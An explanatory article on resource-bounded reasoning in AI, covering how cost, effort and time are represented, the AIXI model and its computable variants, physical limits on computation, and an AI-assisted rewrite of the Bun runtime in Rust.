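# Effort, cost and time in advanced AI: how resource-bounded reasoning differs from instant computation

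## What would it mean for a machine to have a concept of effort, cost or time?

Resource-bounded reasoning is reasoning by agents with limited time, memory and computing power. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy study it largely because the standard theory of rational choice leaves out these limits. That theory assumes that an agent picks the best action given what it knows, without using any time or other resources to decide. Many theoretical models of a superintelligent AI make the same assumption. Real machines use time, energy and hardware for every computation. People also use time and energy to think, and they have words for what that is like, such as effort and tiredness. Whether those words could apply to an advanced AI depends first on what they mean, and they cover several different things.

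A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game before it moves will find a perfect move, but it will lose on time before it can play it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, uses a program of this kind to show what the standard theory misses, and suggests that the program might take 10^50 times too long over a move. Older tournament clocks had a flag that dropped when a player's time was up. The program could in principle detect the flag dropping, just as it detects a move on the board, but no step of its search depends on the flag, so it runs the same search whether it has five minutes, two hours or no clock.

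An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them; it need not think. Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome will follow, the theory works with expected utility, the average over the possible outcomes *o* of an action *a*, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

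A win in chess scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a move that wins 60% of the time and draws 30% has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. An unbounded agent is an idealised agent that calculates this for every possible action instantly and without using any resources. A bounded agent has limits and must account for the time it takes to choose, because even a move that would certainly win scores 0 if the agent runs out of time before playing it. Russell (2017) remarks in *Defining Intelligence* that nobody can build a machine that maximises utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny and fully visible world.

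### Resource use, represented cost and felt effort

The late chess program uses a lot of resources, including processor operations, memory, electricity and time. But every computer uses resources, even a pocket calculator, so heavy use alone is no evidence that a machine has a concept of anything.

A modified version of the program could estimate, before examining another line of play, how many seconds the examination will take and how likely the result is to change its move. If the seconds are worth more than the likely improvement, it plays at once. This version has a represented cost, which is an estimate of resource use that is held inside the system and changes what the system does. A program that writes its running time to a log file that no other part of it reads doesn't meet this definition, because the estimate has no effect on its choices. Neither does a program that is quick but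 contains no estimate of its resource use.

Ordinary software can already represent costs. Automated machine learning tools try different learning algorithms on a set of data and keep the best, and every trial takes computing time. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) explains that these tools typically work under a time limit, but that some related methods also build the cost of finding an improvement into the search itself. Those methods weigh expected gain against cost, which the perfect chess player never does, though nobody supposes that the software minds the cost.

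Felt effort is the unpleasant experience that people report when they think hard. Even in people, it does not always match the other two. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation* separates the measurable demands of a task from a person's experience of them, because someone can find an undemanding task hard or a demanding one easy. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, similarly separate experience from cost, using the example of a child who has both homework and a television. Either choice has costs. Stopping the homework risks a rebuke from the teacher, while continuing means fatigue and a missed episode. Continuing the homework feels effortful, but watching television hardly ever does, even though the child who watches is also overriding a cost.

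Holton and Holton conclude that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as fatigue, pain or boredom, and that the notion of cost does not help explain the feeling. They reject the popular view that the feeling is a conscious reading of what it costs to continue a task. The dispute matters less for machines than one might expect, because even if the popular view is right about people, finding a cost estimate inside a machine would not show that the machine feels effort. An engineer who found one would have found what the feeling measures in people, but would need a further argument, presumably about consciousness in general, to show that the machine experiences it.

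There is also no settled human standard to hold a machine to. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, report that researchers have no agreed definition of effort and list fourteen common stand-ins for it. These include people's own ratings of their exertion, heart rate, pupil size, oxygen consumption and blood lactate. Several of these are closer to resource use than to any feeling.

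### Where a cost can sit

A machine can behave as though it took a cost into account without containing any estimate of that cost, because a person may have made the estimate beforehand. Russell and Subramanian describe a postal machine that reads addresses and jams if a letter is still unsorted when the next one arrives. If the interval between letters is fixed and known, their result for known deadlines implies that the best program is the most accurate reading procedure that finishes in time. An engineer can choose that procedure by timing the candidates in advance. The finished sorter then meets every deadline without a clock, because the engineer has already accounted for the time it needs.

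An observer could easily mistake this sorter for a machine with a concept of deadlines. Speeding up the belt is one way to tell them apart. A machine that represents how long reading takes might switch to a cruder, faster procedure, while this sorter, whose choice of procedure is built in, would keep reading the same way and jam.

A cost can also sit in the system's own objective. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a taxi that waits with its meter running while someone makes up their mind. If a decision has quality *q*, takes time *t*, and each unit of time costs *c*, then the utility is

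U = *q* − *c* × *t*

and an agent that pursues this objective has a reason to be quick even when there is no deadline.

Engineers can write the same kind of subtraction into the training of a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, often at great length, before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the scoring rule deducts a little for every token, a short attempt gets a higher reward than an equally successful longer one.

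The finished model does not necessarily have the cost in an objective of its own. For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function is external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent that solves that problem need not represent it. A model trained with a deduction for each token might learn to estimate how many tokens it is using and tend to keep the number low, or it might equally learn just a habit of short answers. In the second case it would be like the postal sorter, with the training procedure in place of the engineer. A graph of answer lengths would fall the same way in both cases, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

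Finally, a cost can matter to an agent because it affects how well the agent can achieve some other goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose sole final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Saving time or electricity is not part of that goal, but a more efficient algorithm would produce more digits on the same hardware, so the agent has a reason to look for one. For the same reason, it has an interest in resources generally. Bostrom adds that an agent might prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence if acquiring more took too much time or storage.

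These arrangements can produce the same behaviour for years, but they would diverge if computation became instant and free. The pi calculator would no longer have a reason to limit its computation. An agent whose objective subtracts a fixed amount for every operation would still limit it, because the subtraction does not depend on the electricity bill. The postal sorter would keep running the same procedure until an engineer installed a better one.

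### Steps, seconds and events

"How long did it take?" is also ambiguous when asked of a machine. It can refer to the number of computation steps (for a language model, usually tokens), the seconds that passed on an outside clock, or how much happened in the world in the meantime. A faster computer runs the same program in the same number of steps but fewer seconds, and whether that is fast enough depends on the pace of events around it. Ten seconds is a trivial delay for a machine writing a letter but too long for one avoiding an oncoming lorry.

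How many seconds a step takes depends on the hardware and the company that runs it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) measured this on the official service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and found that time increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens. Each additional token added about 0.047 seconds, so a thousand extra tokens of reasoning added about 47 seconds.

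*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) argues that a language model could in theory convert a token count into elapsed time for the text it is producing, provided that its speed is steady and it has some knowledge of that speed. Counting tokens does not help with the text it receives. A user can paste in a long passage within a second or spend an hour on two lines, and the tokens don't show how long either took.

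Most training ignores the pace of events, because the environment waits for the model to act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model on versions of two arcade games, Frogger and Snake, that stand still until the player moves. They then tested it on versions that advance after a set number of tokens and treat the model as having done nothing if it hasn't produced a move by then. With 400 tokens between updates, the model could still play. With 50, it lost at least 97% of its reward. It had learned to play well in games that paused for it, and it kept reasoning when they no longer did.

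*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three clocks to separate the different measures. It has 50 web and game tasks in which a late action can spoil the result, such as bidding in a live auction. The paused clock stops the world while the model computes. The wall clock lets the world run for as long as the computation really takes. The token clock advances the world by one simulated second for every 64 tokens, regardless of how fast the servers are. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Because server speed doesn't affect the token clock, the fall from 70% to 30% comes from how much the model wrote before it acted, at the exchange rate the experimenters chose.

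Russell and Subramanian point out that a deadline seems to belong to the environment but belongs mainly to the utility function, so a fast-moving world does not create deadlines by itself. They compare a deadline to a starter's pistol. Both are events at a particular moment, but the agent loses by acting after the deadline or before the pistol. To represent a deadline, a machine needs some estimate of when an event will come and some connection between that event and the machine's goals.

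### The vending machine

Bostrom warns that describing machines as if they had thoughts and motives causes a good deal of confusion. People say that a vending machine is "taking a long time to think" about their hot chocolate, when it is slow but not thinking, or that a car didn't want to start. Bostrom thinks it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about how much energy it used, since evolution tends to produce creatures that do, but an artificial mind need not care about energy for its own sake.

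He is also wary of the word "drive", which other writers have used for goals that almost any advanced AI would adopt as means to its ends. The word suggests an urge that willpower may or may not resist. Most adults have excellent reasons to fill out a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI might save computing time because it has a reason to, without having an urge to do so.

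People limit how much they think because of constraints particular to humans. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to having one lifetime, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another. For example, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use memorised routines and intermediate goals, and need around 50 moves. With enough computation, a machine could store the shortest solution from every position, which is never more than 20 moves, and would need no intermediate goals. A machine that doesn't get tired still has limits, but they differ from a person's, so it may save computation in different places than a person would.

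Language models have learned from text in which people complain about hard work, so a similar complaint from a model is weak evidence that it represents effort and weaker evidence that it feels effort.

Once these meanings are separate, the general question about advanced AI breaks up into narrower ones. What assumptions go into models of an instantly computing agent, how close could physics let a real machine come to that ideal, and which conclusions about ideal agents still hold when computation uses time and resources? How long should a bounded agent think, if deciding how long to think also takes time, and what should it believe about answers it has not yet worked out? Would an AI limit its use of resources without being told to, and what would it do if its designers made saving them part of its objective? Researchers can test some of this on today's reasoning models, by checking whether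 they use more computation on harder problems and whether they can tell how much time has passed. Whether any of those abilities would amount to a concept of effort, cost or time in a much more capable system is a further question.

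## What do models of an instantly computing agent assume?

The best-known mathematical model of an unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first published in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts by assuming unlimited computing resources and observes that artificial intelligence would still not be trivial. Unlimited computation would be enough for perfect chess, because the rules define winning exactly, but it would not by itself solve driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems as precisely. AIXI is a proposal for how to state such problems precisely. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the aim as a "mathematical (not computational)" definition of general intelligence, and theorists still use the model as an ideal to compare real agents with.

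### One cycle of AIXI

In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and its environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. AIXI's goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles. In one of Hutter's examples, the environment is a series of chess games, each cycle is one move, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it wins a game.

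Both the agent and the environment are Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape and can run any program an ordinary computer can. Two tapes connect the machines, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read.

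If the agent knew which program the environment was running, it could calculate what each action would lead to. It doesn't know, so it considers every possible program. At any point it keeps only those that would have produced exactly the percepts it received in response to its past actions. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so shorter programs get more weight. This weighting is a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief, and Hutter takes it from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

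Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. The shorter one has eight times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Action A brings a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is the true one, and action B brings a reward of 5 only if the longer one is. A has an expected reward of 8/9 and B of 5/9, so AIXI takes A. If B brought 10 instead of 5, its expected reward would be 10/9, and AIXI would take B even though the longer program is less likely to be true.

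The full formula does the same for infinitely many programs and for all the cycles that remain. Write *a*, *e* and *r* for action, percept and reward, with the number of the cycle below the line. In cycle *k*, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the action as

arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ }

ξ = Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*), over all programs *q* that answer a₁ … aₘ with e₁ … eₘ

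The brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term ξ (the Greek letter xi) adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce one complete possible life of the agent, from the first cycle to the last. The past part of that life is what actually happened, and only the future part varies. The sum of rewards to the left of ξ is what the agent would still collect. Σ(eₘ) then averages over the percepts that might arrive in the last cycle, and max(aₘ) picks the last action with the best average. These two steps alternate back to the present, so each later choice can depend on what the agent will have seen by then. At the far left, arg max returns the best action, not its value.

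If an agent has only two possible actions and two possible percepts, looking 20 cycles ahead means considering 4^20 futures, or about 1.1 trillion. For each future, the agent needs a sum over infinitely many programs. In the model, it does all of this instantly, between one percept and its next action.

### Where time and cost drop out

AIXI represents time as a count of interaction cycles. In the chess example, it tries to win as many games as it can in as few moves as it can, since a quick win leaves more of its lifetime for other games. Versions that give less weight to later rewards also measure the delay in cycles. By Hutter's standard for fast learning, a universal agent is optimal if no program could learn in significantly fewer cycles. The formula doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, and it would be the same whether each one took a nanosecond or a million years.

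One reason is that the environment stands still until the agent has written an action to the tape, because the environment's next step is to read that action. Every AIXI environment therefore runs on what Tang and colleagues call a paused clock. An oncoming lorry, for example, would stay where it was until the agent had finished planning.

These models also assume that computation has no effect on the environment. Whether the agent calculates for ten steps or for 10^100, only its private work tape differs. The environment receives the same action, so no environment program could react to the difference. A real processor, by contrast, draws power, heats the room and occupies memory that something else might need.

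The agent therefore never loses reward by thinking. Rewards arrive only in percepts, and an environment that can't detect computation can't reduce the reward because of it. The formula contains nothing like the meter in Russell and Subramanian's taxi example. AIXI could still learn to save other resources. If it controlled a battery-powered robot and got no more reward once the motors had drained the battery, it would learn to move the robot efficiently. But it couldn't learn to save the battery by planning less, because its planning uses no power. It also has no action that would shorten its planning, since the formula prescribes the whole calculation every time.

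These models also leave out the agent's own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its policy, the rule that turns a history into an action, is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI can learn that no reward ever follows a certain action, but it has no hypothesis in which that action cuts the power to its own computer halfway through a calculation.

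The agent also never runs out of space on its work tape, and it never has to guess the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. This second assumption is related to what philosophers call logical omniscience. AIXI doesn't try to save effort because Hutter assumed unlimited computation, so its behavior in this respect is no evidence about how a very intelligent machine would behave.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

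Russell and Subramanian's perfect chess program is far too slow to use, but it would eventually finish. AIXI is uncomputable, which means no program could work out its actions correctly in every case, however long it ran.

The difficulty is finding every program that fits the history. Running a program is the obvious way to check it, but some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no general procedure can tell those apart from programs that just need longer. A computer could run all programs side by side and add each one's weight once it had reproduced the history. The total would rise towards the correct value of ξ, but nobody could tell how far it still had to rise.

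In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction that no version of AIXI is computable. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's choices. Someone could then write an environment that contains a copy of the program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, but a reward of 1 in every cycle from the agent's first departure onwards. Since the agent runs the same program as the copy, it never departs and never earns a reward, and it eventually learns to expect almost no reward from continuing to match the copy.

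But this environment is a program, so it had some weight *w* in AIXI's calculation from the beginning. It also fits the history perfectly, so AIXI never lowers its weight below *w*. The expected value of departing therefore stays at *w* or above, while the expected value of carrying on falls towards zero. Once the value of carrying on is below *w*, the best action is to depart. The program that was supposed to compute AIXI's choices doesn't depart, so it wasn't computing them.

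Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, which means that a program that keeps revising its guess will eventually settle on the right answer. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. They hold that an ideal of perfect agency must be limit computable to be useful in guiding practical research, and they show that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it for an unlimited future, is not. Their proof relies on a specially constructed universal machine to run the hypotheses, whereas the proof that AIXI is uncomputable holds for every universal machine.

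Leike and Hutter identify two obstacles. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that keeps improving its estimates might then switch between them forever. Either action would be fine, but it is hard to establish that they are tied. The second is that Hutter's original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. In their example, an agent can take either a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, or a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever and gives no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent takes the tiny reward.

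The weaker version removes both obstacles by counting all rewards, including those in futures that end, and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. This version is limit computable even when the agent's future is unlimited, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually become good and stay good. The result supports much of Hutter's earlier remark that AIXI's output is "still approximable", but not all of it. It would not help an agent with a deadline much, because nobody can know when the guesses have reached that point, and the guess available after an hour or a century may still be bad.

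### AIXItl, a version with limits

Hutter's own computable version of the model is AIXItl, in which *t* limits computing time per cycle and *l* limits program length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first considers applying these limits to the environment programs, so that the agent would ignore any hypothesis that was too long or too slow. That would make the calculation finite, but the agent would still plan by brute force. Hutter points out that in chess it would only be sure to outdo other brute-force searchers with time *t* per move, which are very poor players.

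AIXItl searches through agents instead. It considers every program of up to *l* bits, whatever method the program uses to choose actions. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the reward still to come, and AIXItl carries out the action with the highest rating.

A worthless candidate could win every time by giving itself an enormous rating. AIXItl therefore admits only candidates with a proof that their ratings never exceed their expected reward under AIXI's own weighting of environments. To find them, it checks whether each bit string of a chosen length is a valid proof of this kind about some program, and keeps the proven programs that are short enough. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the remaining candidates on the history so far, stops any that have not answered after *t* steps, and sets their ratings for that cycle to zero. It takes the action proposed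 by the candidate with the highest rating, receives the next percept, and passes it to all the candidates, which can reuse their work from earlier cycles.

Since there are about 2^*l* programs to run, a cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. A length of 400 bits is 50 bytes, which holds 50 characters of plain text, less than an ordinary sentence. At that length, the factor 2^*l* is already about 2.6 × 10^120, and each further byte multiplies it by 256. No foreseeable hardware could run that many steps.

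The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of *p*² × 2^*p* steps for proofs of *p* bits. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. Even if the proofs were only 100 bytes long, AIXItl would have to check about 6.7 × 10^240 strings before its first action.

Hutter proves an optimality theorem: AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that respects the limits and has a short enough proof that its ratings are not too high. One program is "effectively" at least as intelligent as another if its rating is at least as high in every situation. The theorem therefore compares programs by the reward they can justify expecting rather than the reward they actually get. It leaves out programs that act very well but can't support their choices with high ratings that are provably not too high. Hutter admits that such programs might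 exist, though he doubts that the ability to produce good actions can be completely separate from the ability to justify them.

The theorem also compares AIXItl only with rivals limited to *t* steps per cycle, while AIXItl itself takes about 2^*l* times as many. A rival that used as many steps as AIXItl would exceed the limit, so the theorem would not apply to it. Hutter says that the best conceivable result would be an agent that matched every rival limited to *t* steps while using no more than *t* steps itself, but that such an agent may not exist. The factor of 2^*l* doesn't depend on the task, but it can still make a machine miss a deadline.

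Like the postal sorter, AIXItl works within a time limit that an engineer chose, and doesn't consider whether using less time would be better. A candidate program that answers in three steps has no advantage over one that uses all *t*, and the environment waits while AIXItl runs every candidate. Hutter's slides list several computable relatives of AIXI, including MC-AIXI-CTW, a single agent that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman from scratch. The slides plot its reward per cycle against its experience, but don't show how much computing each cycle took.

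### Expecting a world that is quick to compute

AIXI's weights depend on a program's length and ignore its running time. A 100-bit program that needs longer than the age of the universe to produce one percept gets the same weight as a 100-bit program that produces one immediately. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative called the speed prior. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has seen any evidence. *The New AI* describes the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest. Its central postulate is that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time *t* is at most inversely proportional to *t*. If *t* is ten times as long, the upper limit is one tenth as high.

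Two rules might fit every digit a sealed device has displayed so far but disagree about the next one. One rule is 100 bits long and takes a billion steps to produce the digits, while the other is 110 bits long and takes ten steps. By length alone, the slow rule is 1,024 times as probable as the fast one. Dividing each weight by the running time, which is one way to satisfy the postulate, makes the fast rule about 98,000 times as probable, so the two agents will predict different digits.

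The agent now considers the running time of the process that produces the digits. It expects a fast rule because it believes that slow processes are rare. Its own thinking is still assumed to take no time or energy, so none of these probabilities would change if an engineer moved it to a computer a thousand times slower or raised the price of electricity. An agent with limited time or energy for thinking might be convinced that the slow rule was the true one, yet guess the next digit because computing it was not worth a billion steps.

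An agent can assume that its world is easy to compute and still need a lot of computation to predict it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant of the speed prior that learns to predict any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. This prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but the time the paper establishes for computing it is doubly exponential. The function 2^(2^*n*), for example, has a 309-digit value when *n* is 10. The paper also proves that polynomial time is not enough to compute either this variant or Schmidhuber's version.

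### Agents inside their own world

Researchers have more recently tried to model the agent as part of its environment. One reason is that AIXI can't describe anything as powerful as itself. AIXI is uncomputable, whereas a computer can at least approximate each of its hypotheses from below, as in the rising total for ξ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI meets another, the true environment contains an AIXI and so is not among either agent's hypotheses.

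Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as coming from outside, whereas joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that explain both, including its own behaviour. They test it in perhaps the simplest possible environment, which returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's prediction method learns this rule easily, but joint AIXI never reliably learns it on some action sequences chosen to make learning as hard as possible.

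The probabilities in these models add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every environment that involves no chance. Even without this small correction, the failure may never occur in practice, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the ones that cause it. Wyeth and Hutter leave that question open.

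Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older design, reflective AIXI, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Because the agent and its hypotheses can all consult the oracle, the agent is no longer more powerful than the things it reasons about, and it can form correct beliefs about a world that contains others like it. Reflective AIXI even has an anytime algorithm. But Wyeth and Hutter say its one serious limitation is that it is still a computationally unbounded model, and they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. An agent that already has the result of every calculation gains nothing from a faster algorithm, whereas Bostrom's pi-calculating agent has a reason to look for one.

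An agent's model of the world can therefore include its actions without including its thinking. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape, so the environment carries out the agent's computation, and nothing makes the environment pause while it does. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being part of one's environment, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes too little about the agent for much to follow.

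## How close to instant could a real machine come?

A real computer is part of its environment, so its calculations obey the same physical laws. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* lists three limits that engineering cannot remove: information cannot travel faster than light, erasing it produces heat, and a given amount of energy allows only so many operations per second. Machines could still be vastly faster than today's within these limits, but every computation would take some time.

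### Heat and energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the limit on heat. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a single watt would cover the erasure of more than 10^20 bits every second.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must release this much heat. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because its output determines its input, but AND loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run on reversible operations alone. A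 computer could then draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards. It would still make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so Lloyd expects every computer to release some heat in practice.

Reversible operations do not help with the limit on speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, count how many distinct states a physical system can pass through in a given time. Each step of a computation must take the machine from one state to another that differs detectably from it, so the count also limits computation. If *E* is the machine's average energy above its lowest possible level and *h* is Planck's constant, then

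operations per second ≤ 4*E* / *h*

One joule allows at most about 6 × 10^33 operations per second. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up. An older limit depends on how widely the energy is spread around its average, and the stricter of the two limits applies. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) prove in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that a system can reach this combined limit exactly only if the spread equals the average energy. Otherwise, it can get arbitrarily close.

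Lloyd applies the speed limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that he calls the ultimate laptop. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd generously estimates that an ordinary computer of 2001 could perform 10^14, so the ultimate laptop would be about 5 × 10^36 times as fast. It would still be too slow to run Russell and Subramanian's perfect chess program. If the program takes 10^50 times too long on an ordinary computer, the ultimate laptop would need around a hundred million years for a move that should take three minutes.

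Nobody is likely to build such a machine. Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for stricter limits, a thousand times lower for a machine that works in parallel and a billion times lower for one that performs operations one after another. By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus might manage 10^40 operations per second, still 10^26 times the speed of the 2001 computer.

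All the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, according to Lloyd. A single cycle of AIXItl would need at least that many if its candidate programs were 50 bytes long.

### A signal across the Earth

Operations per second measure how many operations a machine performs in total, not how quickly it can complete a chain of steps that depend on each other. The ultimate laptop is about 10 centimetres across. In the time light takes to cross it, each of its bits could change about ten billion times, so its parts would have to do most of their work without exchanging signals. Dividing the energy among more parts does not raise the total number of operations per second, because each part slows down in proportion. Lloyd finds that the machine could work fully serially only if it were compressed into a black hole.

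Over longer distances the delay is easier to picture. Imagine a mind that does in one second as much thinking as a person does in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Its subjective time is the time on an outside clock multiplied by its speed-up. In 53 milliseconds, light covers about 15,900 kilometres, enough to link places on opposite sides of the Earth. For this mind the signal takes

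0.053 seconds × 1,000,000 = 53,000 seconds

or about 15 subjective hours, and a question and its answer take about 29. A person would barely notice the same delay on a telephone call. "Subjective" refers here to how much thinking the mind could do in the meantime, and implies nothing about whether it would find the wait tedious.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a system that thinks faster than people a speed superintelligence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes Bostrom's two other types: a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The distinction matters for delays because a speed superintelligence with human-level judgement would order the same experiments as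 a human scientist and then wait for the results. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) mentions laboratories that make short proteins to order within 72 hours, which would be about 8,200 subjective years for a mind running a million times faster.

### Waiting and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, says how much a project gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes to work that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

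1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Take a ten-day project with nine days of thinking and one day of waiting for a delivery. If the thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 days. If it becomes a million times as fast, the thinking takes less than a second, but the project still takes a day. However fast the thinking gets, the speed-up can't exceed ten.

The same formula applies to adding processors, where *p* is the share of the work that can be divided among them. Some work can't be divided because its steps must happen in order. Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that must happen one after another, and he observes that nobody could have invented transistors before someone had discovered electricity. Human neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred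 sequential steps, though billions of neurons may take part in each. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about 10^14 sequential steps in a day.

He adds that the speed of sequential steps had hardly risen since 2004, because chip makers had mostly added processors that work side by side. A language model's reasoning is also sequential, since each token depends on the ones before it. A second data centre would let a company run more copies of the model, but would not by itself make any one copy reason faster.

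### What took eleven days

The rewriting of Bun in May 2026 shows how these limits combine. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the model looking good. But the result is in real use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

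The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, in which one copy of the model typically wrote code, two or more looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. Up to 64 copies worked at once. After 11 days, the Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

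At their fastest, the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute. At that speed they could have written the million or so lines of the finished port in 13 hours, or 5% of the 11 days. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives rough durations for the main stages: two days to write the first full draft, 12 hours to fix the errors that stopped it from compiling, two days of tests on Sumner's machine, and three days of tests on Bun's build servers. None of the code in the completed draft worked, and it had about 16,000 compiler errors.

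The model also did a lot of work in the later stages, and Sumner does not say how much of the time it spent thinking and how much waiting. Several of the delays he describes would have been just as long with a faster model. Some tests take more than a minute each, and one checks that Bun notices a changed file a hundred times in a row. A single slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. The copies also got in each other's way at first, because some used commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work.

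An infinitely fast model might have avoided most of the failed attempts, but someone would still have had to run the full test suite at least once on every platform to confirm that the port worked.

The port also depended heavily on parallel work. The model produced 690 million output tokens, which would have taken a single copy just over a year at the 0.047 seconds per token measured on DeepSeek's service. Claude may well have run at a different speed, but no plausible speed would have let one copy finish in 11 days. Sumner could use 64 copies because most of the 1,448 files could be divided among them for translation.

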